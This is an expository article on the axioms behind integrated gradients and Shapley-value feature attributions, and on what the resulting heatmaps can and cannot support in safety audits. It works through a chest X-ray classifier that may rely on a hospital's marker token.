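# Attribution Axioms and Safety Claims: What Integrated Gradients, Shapley Values and Related Methods Guarantee

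## What an attribution is and what a safety claim asks of it

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and a single input and returns a number for each feature of the input, dividing the credit for the output among them. The features might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns in a row of loan application data. With images, people usually colour each pixel by its number to make a heatmap, or saliency map.

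Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two owe much of their reputation to theorems. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG), which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each is the only method within a certain class that satisfies a particular short list of axioms, and advocates recommend it for that reason.

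Attributions matter for safety when someone bases a decision on one. A safety claim is a statement about how a model behaves or works, where a decision to deploy, restrict or trust the model depends on the claim.

### The hospital tag

Suppose a classifier scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of each X-ray to mark left and right, and because tokens differ between hospitals, the token reveals which hospital took the image. An auditor runs an attribution method on a batch of X-rays, and the attribution maps are bright over the lungs and nearly dark over the token. The auditor reports that the model ignores the token, and the hospital starts using the system.

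The auditor had good reason to check. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test X-rays from these two by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Identifying the hospital can therefore help a network predict the label. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's, and its heatmaps highlighted the token. The token was hardly necessary, though. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, about 36 of the 49 regions in the network's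 final grid were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An auditor who correctly judges whether a model relies on the token may therefore still misjudge whether it relies on the hospital.

The auditor is invented, but real papers make the same inference. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system for fourteen labels. It applied seven attribution methods, including IG and a version of SHAP, to confirmed positive cases and concluded that predictions are "based on anatomically relevant areas instead of dataset-specific confounders". The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how well the maps matched expert outlines of disease. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) says that people frequently believe attribution scores reveal what a model has learned, which is the belief behind this inference. Hospitals that show a heatmap beside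 each prediction also rely on the reader to notice when it highlights the wrong place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this at outside hospitals and found that a map's plausibility did not reliably indicate whether the classifier's decision was right.

### Gradients, baselines and three formulas

A model here is a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number. If the model scores several diseases, $f$ is the score for the disease under study. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. An attribution is a vector $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ in which $\phi_i$ is the share of credit, positive or negative, given to feature $i$. The tag covers many pixels, so "the attribution to the tag" means the sum of $\phi_i$ over those pixels.

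The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

and each entry is the rate at which the output rises when feature $i$ rises by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. The plainest attribution method reports these numbers and stops.

Credit, however, usually involves a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that people who blame a cause for an outcome have in mind what would have happened without it. In an attribution, a baseline $x'$ stands in for that absence. For images it is often a black picture, for text a vector of zeros; some methods use a whole collection of reference inputs. IG compares the input with the baseline as follows:

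$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the input, at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the points along the line are versions of the X-ray that gradually brighten from black to the original image. The integral is the average of feature $i$'s gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over between 20 and 300 points.

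The Shapley value has no film. It adds the features one at a time:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, with $|S|$ members. The value function $v(S)$ is the output assigned to the case where only the features in $S$ are known. One simple way to define it is to give the features in $S$ their real values, give the rest their baseline values, and run the model. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. The sum is therefore the average contribution of feature $i$ over all orderings. The number of groups doubles with every added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and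 Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about twenty features, beyond which one has to estimate or exploit special structure in the model.

### The same answer on a linear model

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to do by hand. A linear model forecasts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

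$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and the forecast is $115,000. The baseline is no investment.

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. Multiply each by the change from the baseline and the credit comes to 105,000 dollars and 10,000 dollars. (The paper prints 1,000 for the latter, a slip.)

For IG, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1.05 at every point of the line, so its average is 1.05 and the attribution is again 105,000. The same calculation gives 10,000 for the second attribution.

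The Shapley value averages each investment's contribution over the two orders in which they can arrive. If the first investment arrives first, the forecast goes from 0 to 105,000 and then to 115,000. If the second arrives first, it goes from 0 to 10,000 and then to 115,000. In both orders the first investment adds 105,000 and the second adds 10,000, so the averages are the same two numbers.

None of this depends on the figures. For any linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, all three calculations give

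$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

because the gradient never varies and because feature $i$ adds the same amount whichever group it joins. Ancona and colleagues prove the agreement for several methods with a zero baseline, including occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records the drop in the output. Lundberg and Lee obtain the Shapley version for independent features, with the average value of each feature as the baseline.

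The plain gradient ranks the second investment higher, while every other method ranks the first higher. Neither ranking is an error, because the gradient shows where an extra dollar would earn the most and the products show where the 115,000 came from. The terms "local" and "global" are used inconsistently for these two kinds of attribution, so it is worth checking the formula. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient local and the product global. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights global, since they are the same for every input, and weight times input local.

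The attributions in that formula depend a good deal on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is an average client who put 90,000 into the first investment and 2,000 into the second, for a forecast of 114,500. Our investor's forecast is 500 higher, and the attributions are plus 10,500 for the first investment and minus 10,000 for the second. The second attribution has changed from positive to negative, although the model and the investor are the same and an extra dollar in the second investment still adds ten to the forecast.

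A zero attribution is also ambiguous. A feature gets zero either because its weight is zero or because it equals its baseline value, however large its weight. For example, if a linear model scores an X-ray and the baseline is an all-black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero.

### Why the argument moved to axioms

The methods can disagree on nonlinear models. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit because neither can raise the output while the other is at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

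"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" considers the obvious experiments for testing an attribution method. One is to scramble the pixels with the highest attributions and see how far the score falls, since a good method should find pixels that matter. But a scrambled picture is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution lies inside it. But the surroundings can be legitimate evidence, as in the paper's example of a cabbage butterfly, where the attribution map also highlights the leaf.

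The X-ray case shows this difficulty. Suppose the auditor's maps had highlighted the token. The model might rely on the token, which would be a fault in the model, or the method might have assigned credit wrongly. The auditor can paint over the token and see whether the score changes, but a grey square in the corner of an X-ray is unusual, and could itself change the score. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data, a faulty model and a faulty method. Judging the maps by eye doesn't solve the problem, because people favour the explanation closest to what they expected, as Ancona and colleagues point out. Here, everyone expects the map to highlight the lungs.

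Sundararajan and colleagues first stated some properties that any attribution method should have, then asked which methods provably have them. One is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, as 105,000 and 10,000 add up to 115,000. Sarpong and Commey stress that a statement like "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method rather than a hypothesis about a dataset, so it doesn't have to be re-tested on X-rays, for example.

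An axiom rules out only the artefacts that violate it, and in the min example two reasonable methods still disagree once the axioms are imposed. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore seem a little generous in saying that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method, which would leave only the data and the model as possible sources. The larger gap is that a theorem about how a method divides credit does not by itself establish what a particular X-ray classifier does, and the auditor's report was about the classifier.

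### Five claims

"The model ignores the hospital tag" is one of five kinds of statement that people try to support with attributions. In the X-ray case they are:

1. The model depends on the feature. For at least one X-ray, a different token would give a different score.
2. The model does not depend on the feature. There is no X-ray on which a different token would change the score.
3. Changing the feature moves the output in a given direction or by a given amount. Put the NIH token on this Mount Sinai picture and the pneumonia score falls.
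4. The finding carries over. What the auditor saw in one batch also holds for next month's patients, for another hospital, or for the network after its next round of training.
5. The model reaches its answer by a given process. It first computes which hospital the picture comes from and then shifts the score towards that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The second claim is the denial of the first, but it needs very different evidence. A single pair of X-rays that differ only in the token can establish dependence. Independence is a claim about every X-ray, including those not yet taken, and one has to specify whether "every" covers all possible arrangements of pixels or only pictures that a hospital might produce. Reassurances tend to be claims of independence, as the auditor's was.

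The third claim is more specific than the first because it specifies a change and its result. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this kind of causal effect from attribution. A feature's causal effect is how the prediction changes when someone intervenes on that feature, whereas an attribution divides up the prediction's difference from a reference.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make similar distinctions for research on the internals of language models. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: which things occur together, what happens when one intervenes, and what would have happened in the same case under an intervention that nobody made. Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If some internal activity predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from it. If altering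 the activity changes the refusal rate, the researcher may say that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round the refusal), which would be a claim of the fourth kind, or that the activity is *the* mechanism of refusal, which would be a claim of the fifth.

The fourth claim covers both new patients and retraining, which are easy to confuse. New patients are new inputs to the same function, whereas retraining produces a new function, so a finding that is supposed to survive retraining is about the training procedure and the data. Even the requirement for new patients is hard to meet in radiology. When Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together, it scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

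That network also illustrates the fifth claim. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's pictures alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, compared with 0.931 on the mixture. Zech and colleagues thought it had probably calibrated its scores to each hospital's pneumonia rate. To test this, they built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. A network trained with equal rates scored 0.739 on the two hospitals combined and 0.732 in Indiana. One trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 and 0.641. This is strong evidence that the networks use the hospital, but it doesn't show whether they compute the hospital as a separate step or add up hundreds of small cues that differ between the two sites. Two networks could differ in this way and still give every X-ray the same score. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper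 that they did not address interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

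## The axioms behind integrated gradients

The case for IG rests on a list of axioms and an argument that no other method satisfies them all. The axioms are short, and their implications for a model take only a few lines to derive. The uniqueness argument is harder, and the version published in 2017 had gaps that took several years to close.

### What each axiom forbids

*Sensitivity* applies when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature. If the outputs also differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the plain gradient fails this test on a network with a single unit:

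$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. So $f$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only $x$ can have caused the increase, but the gradient at 2 is zero. IG averages the slope over the whole line from baseline to input. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x$ gives an attribution of 1.

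*Dummy*, the complementary axiom, requires a method to assign zero attribution to a variable if changing it never changes the function's output at any input. A method that satisfies this axiom cannot highlight a pixel that has no effect on the network's output.

*Implementation invariance* requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues use it against DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through a network unit by unit. Their example is a pair of small networks:

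$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ are the same function, since both return 0 below $x_1 = 1$ and the positive part of $x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ above it. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each outputs 1. DeepLIFT scales the credit at each unit by the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input. In $f$ the argument of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT passes back half of each change, giving 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$ the argument and output both go from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT passes back each change in full, giving 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it uses only the gradients of the function. An auditor would not want a finding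 to change because a programmer moved a constant. However, IG cannot distinguish networks that reach the same outputs by different routes, which matters for claims about mechanism.

*Completeness*, introduced above, makes the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

*Linearity* requires that when models are combined linearly, their attributions combine in the same way. For example, if a hospital averages the scores of two pneumonia networks, the attributions for the averaged score must be the average of the two networks' attributions. Taking absolute values before drawing a heatmap breaks linearity, because a positive attribution in one network can no longer offset a negative one in the other.

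*Symmetry* applies to two variables that can be swapped without ever changing the output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions, so a method can't give one a larger attribution because it comes first in the list.

### Where completeness comes from

Completeness is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a line. Let $g(t) = f(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output at a point on the line from baseline to input. By the chain rule,

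$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. On the right, each term integrates to $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sensitivity follows from completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor $x_j - x'_j$ is zero for all the others, so the attribution of the feature that changed must equal the whole difference in output.

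Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) derived completeness by assuming that $f$ is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. The Cantor staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point, so IG would give it an attribution of 0 where completeness requires 1. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring that the function's steepness have an upper limit (the Lipschitz condition) and that the function be differentiable at almost every point of the line from the baseline to the input.

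Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives on the line $x_1 = x_2$, so with a baseline of (0, 0), IG is undefined at the input (1, 1). Software still returns a value because it follows some convention for the gradient at a kink.

People disagree about whether an attribution method should satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues value it most where people use the numerical score itself, as an insurer does when setting a premium. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, adopts it for tracing influence between the internal layers of a network. One reader replied, "I think I get off the train on 'Completeness'", because they thought no sensible way of dividing credit has this property. The post's side argued that attributions without some such bound are hardly attributions.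 I don't fully agree with either side. Completeness usefully ensures that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, but they can still credit the wrong feature.

### From many paths to one

The straight line played no special part in that derivation. Any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ from baseline to input gives attributions that add up correctly:

$$\phi_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

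Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. All of them satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and different paths generally give different attributions.

The 2017 argument for IG has two steps. The first uses a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its users. From this theorem, the paper argues that path methods are the only ones that satisfy those four axioms. The second step uses symmetry to choose among the paths.

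Lerma and Lucas illustrate the second step with $f = x_1 x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The attribution to $x_1$ is the integral of $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$, which is the area under the path inside the unit square. The attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The two variables are interchangeable here, so symmetry requires equal areas. A path that bulges to only one side of the diagonal makes them unequal. The diagonal and some other curves split the square evenly, but for any path that leaves the diagonal, one can build a symmetric function that is flat except where the path bulges, and on that function the two attributions differ.

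### The gaps and their repair

Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, noticed that it relies on assumptions that hold for costs but not for neural networks. It assumes that costs start at zero and never fall when somebody demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when an input increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this allows methods that the theorem excludes.

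The counterexample uses $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and back down to (1, 0). $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 on the way across, and $x_2$ gets −1 on the way down. These sum to 0, which matches the change in output between baseline and input, and this path method satisfies all four axioms. But $x_2$ gets −1 even though its value is the same in the input as in the baseline, and a path that never doubles back would have given both features zero.

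The problem is clearer when the same detour is applied to $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$. Only $x_1$ differs between baseline and input, and the output rises from 0 to 1. But along the detour, $x_1$ changes while $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ has no effect on the output. The output rises only on the last leg, as $x_2$ returns to 0. The attributions are therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which satisfies completeness but violates sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness implies sensitivity only for monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

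Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, anywhere between the baseline and the input. With this axiom added to completeness, linearity and dummy, the theorem holds again, so every method that satisfies all four is a monotone path method or an average of several. They left open whether some method satisfies the original axioms without being an average of path methods at all.

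The second step had a gap too. Symmetry applies only when two features share a baseline value and also share an input value. Lerma and Lucas showed that otherwise nothing forces the path to be straight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simple bent path for features between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

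The path moves two features together when they change by the same amount, so symmetry holds, and it curves when they change by different amounts. For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), the output is ½. IG attributes 0.25 to each feature, while the bent path attributes 0.4 and 0.1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also found that bent paths satisfy a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping two features' values must swap their attributions.

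In the published version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and *affine scale invariance*, which requires attributions to stay the same under a change of units. If a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and someone converts the model, the input and the baseline to Celsius, the temperature should get the same credit. Rescaling can turn any baseline and input into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), provided every feature differs between them, so the path must have the same shape for every such pair. In the rescaled pair, all features start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry forces them to move together along a straight line.

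The original claim is still repeated without the later corrections. Apollo Research argues in a post that Friedman's theorem leaves only path methods, then adds its own axiom about rotating a layer's coordinates. The first step requires non-decreasing positivity, as the 2017 argument did.

### Where IG and the Shapley value part

The repaired theorem applies only to methods that use a *single* path. If averages over paths are allowed, the Shapley value satisfies every axiom so far, including the two added ones. It averages the attributions from $d!$ paths, each of which switches the features from baseline to input one at a time.

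For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), IG gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½) because they use different paths. IG uses a straight line along which $x_1$ is the smaller input, so $x_1$ is credited with the full 1. The Shapley value averages over two paths along the edges of the rectangle, one for each order of changing the features. On each path, the feature that changes second is credited with the full 1, so each feature averages ½.

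Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, connect the two answers. They divide each feature's move into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute Shapley values for the steps. One step per feature gives the ordinary Shapley value, and as the steps shrink the result approaches IG. With two steps per feature, the attributions in the min example are (⅔, ⅓). On German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applications, accounting for how features interact along the way changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

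Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more lopsided example, $f = x_1^{100}x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The Shapley value splits the output equally, because the output is zero if either feature is missing. IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. They find the equal split naive, but it seems fair if the question is how much the output depends on having each feature at all. The features differ in how much small changes to them matter. A 1% increase in $x_1$ multiplies the output by about 2.7, while a 1% increase in $x_2$ multiplies it by 1.01.

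Excluding the Shapley value by axiom, rather than by considering only single-path methods, requires an assumption that favours IG. One such axiom, *proportionality*, requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), IG divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, as proportionality requires, while the Shapley value divides it into 19 and 45. Another axiom, *symmetric monotonicity*, requires that if one model's slope in one feature never exceeds another model's slope in some other feature, the first feature's credit per unit of change must not exceed the second's.

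| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | It averages many paths |
| Any baseline method | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
| Any baseline method | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity, and non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks | Symmetric monotonicity |
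| Any baseline method, on analytic functions | Credit for products of powers in proportion to the powers, plus a continuity condition | The rule for powers |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing money than for explaining a network. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best. IG is therefore the unique method only relative to a particular set of axioms.

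The theorems also don't show that the straight line is a good path for studying a network. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the choice of how to attribute along it. Their axioms force the line integral once a path is chosen, but leave the choice of path open. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can produce wrong attributions and replace them with curves fitted to a geometry on the input space. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the result preserves symmetry. But each model then has its own path, and the average of two models has a third, so linearity fails in general.

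### A non-zero attribution proves dependence

Dummy gives zero attribution to any variable on which the function does not depend, so the function must depend on any variable with nonzero attribution. For IG, if $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$ is not zero, the gradient for feature $i$ must be nonzero at some point on the line, and a small change in feature $i$ alone changes the output there.

Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they call for. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, IG attributed a "yes/no" prediction partly to the word "charles", although a first name should be irrelevant to that classification. The non-zero attribution is useful because it proves that the network's function depends on the numbers that encode the word.

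It proves less than one might hope about real inputs. The point at which the feature matters lies somewhere on the line, and most of the line consists of inputs that nobody will ever submit. Suppose a toy X-ray model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2),$$

where $x_1$ is the brightness of the hospital token and $x_2$ the brightness of the lungs. Suppose too that $x_2$ is 2 in every real X-ray. The second factor is then zero, and no change to the token affects the score of any real X-ray. With a black baseline and an input of (1, 2), IG nevertheless gives the token ¼ and the lungs −¼, because the model does respond to the token in the dim pictures along the first half of the line. The function depends on the token, as the theorem guarantees, but the hospital would never see the effect. To show an effect on real X-rays, the auditor still needs a real pair that differ only in the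 token.

Like IG, every other path method provides this guarantee, and so does the Shapley value when baseline values replace missing features. The guarantee can fail when missing features are handled differently, as in conditional Shapley values, which fill them in using correlated features.

### A zero attribution proves nothing

Let $f(x) = x(2 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The gradient, $2 - 2x$, falls steadily from 2 to −2 along the line and averages zero, so IG gives $x$ an attribution of zero even though $f$ depends on $x$. The attribution stays zero if $f$ is multiplied by a thousand, so a zero attribution does not limit how large the feature's effect can be.

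Any method that satisfies completeness, including the Shapley value, gives the same result. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Here that difference is zero and there is only one feature, so its attribution must be zero.

IG can give zero to a feature that matters because of cancellation, because the feature equals its baseline value, as in the linear model earlier, or because the function is flat in that feature along the line and steep elsewhere. The last happens in the min example, where IG gives $x_2$ zero even though lowering $x_2$ from 3 to ½ would halve the output. The attribution to a whole region can also be zero because positive and negative pixel attributions cancel in the sum.

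If a feature's attribution is zero at every possible input, the function does not depend on that feature. Every point on the line from the baseline to an input is itself a possible input, so the gradient's average from the baseline up to each point must be zero. That can happen only if the gradient is zero at almost every point on the line, and the same holds for every line out of the baseline. The auditor, however, had only one batch of X-rays. A dark patch over the token in that batch could come from a model that ignores the token or from one that relies on it heavily.

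### The choice of baseline

All of these results hold for any baseline, and the axioms don't specify which one to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and also conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition matters because an imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the change. For images they suggest a black baseline, though they note that random noise is equally free of objects. For text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual word, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

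A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, which is a serious defect if the picture shows a blackbird, the example that Lundstrom and colleagues use. A white baseline is the danger for the hospital token, because metal blocks X-rays and shows up white. With that baseline, a pure white token gets exactly zero attribution for any model.

The choice of baseline also affects IG's test scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for 500 ImageNet photographs on DiffID, where higher is better. On the same network, IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

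A common remedy is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, a version of IG that draws its baselines from a reference distribution, usually the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of the axioms carry over, with completeness now measured from the average output over the baselines. Dummy also carries over, so a non-zero attribution still proves that the function depends on the input. But an attribution of zero can now also arise because the attributions from different baselines cancel. For $f(x) = x$ and an input of 1, a baseline of 0 gives +1 and a baseline of 2 gives −1, so the average is 0.

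An explicit baseline does make clear what the comparison is. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point, and cautions against using an average state that never occurs in the system under study. In its tests on a simplified model of atmospheric convection, with the average state as the baseline, IG gave every variable little importance near the centre of the system's range. This is expected from the formula, since states near the average barely differ from the baseline, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the variables matter little to the model being explained. Apollo Research considered both zero and the average activation as baselines for internal layers. Its post reports that either can break completeness from one layer to the next, and that Apollo had no principled way to choose.

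### Approximating the integral

Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum, so the attributions it computes are not exact. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and using more points if they don't.

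Rounding error aside, a non-zero attribution still proves that the function depends on the feature when a sum approximates the integral. If the function ignores a feature, its gradient with respect to that feature is zero at every sampled point, so the sum is also zero. The size of the attribution can be wrong, however. With 50 points, the formula in the 2017 paper gives $x(2-x)$ an attribution of −0.08 instead of 0.

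Small attributions are less reliable. If a pneumonia score is 0.9 above the baseline's, a 5% error in the total is 0.045, which is larger than an attribution of 0.03 for a single token. The check on the total can also pass when the individual attributions are badly wrong. Let $s$ be a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between 0.501 and 0.509, and let $f = s(x_1) - s(x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. With 100 evenly spaced points at 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, no point lands on the ramp, so both computed attributions are zero, and they add up to the correct total of zero.

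## Shapley values and the problem of the missing feature

The Shapley value has its own uniqueness theorem, with a short and complete proof. But the theorem is about cooperative games, so it applies to a model only after someone has turned the model into a game. There are several ways to do that, and one can give credit to a feature that gets none under another.

### What Shapley proved

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(S)$ each group $S$ could earn by itself, where the empty group earns nothing. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for dividing $v(N)$, the payoff of the whole set, satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to $v(N)$. *Symmetry* requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. *Dummy* requires a share of zero for a player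 who adds nothing to any group. *Linearity* requires a player's share in the sum of two games to be the sum of that player's shares in each. The rule gives each player the average, over all orderings of the players, of the amount that player adds to the group of players who come before.

To see why, pick a group $T$ and let $u_T$ be the game that pays 1 to any group containing all of $T$ and 0 to every other group. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, in exactly one way, so linearity settles the shares in every game. With two players,

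$$v = v(\{1\})\,u_{\{1\}} + v(\{2\})\,u_{\{2\}} + \bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]\,u_{\{1,2\}},$$

so each player gets what they would earn alone, plus half of whatever the pair gains or loses by cooperating.

Without linearity, the other three axioms don't single out the Shapley value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe another rule that satisfies them, which gives dummies nothing and splits the payoff equally among everyone else. In the investor example, it would credit each investment with 57,500 dollars. They quote a game theory textbook that calls linearity "mathematically convenient", since adding two games has no obvious meaning for the players. Adding models is more meaningful because people often average them, and Kumar and colleagues accept that attributions for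 additive models would be useless without linearity.

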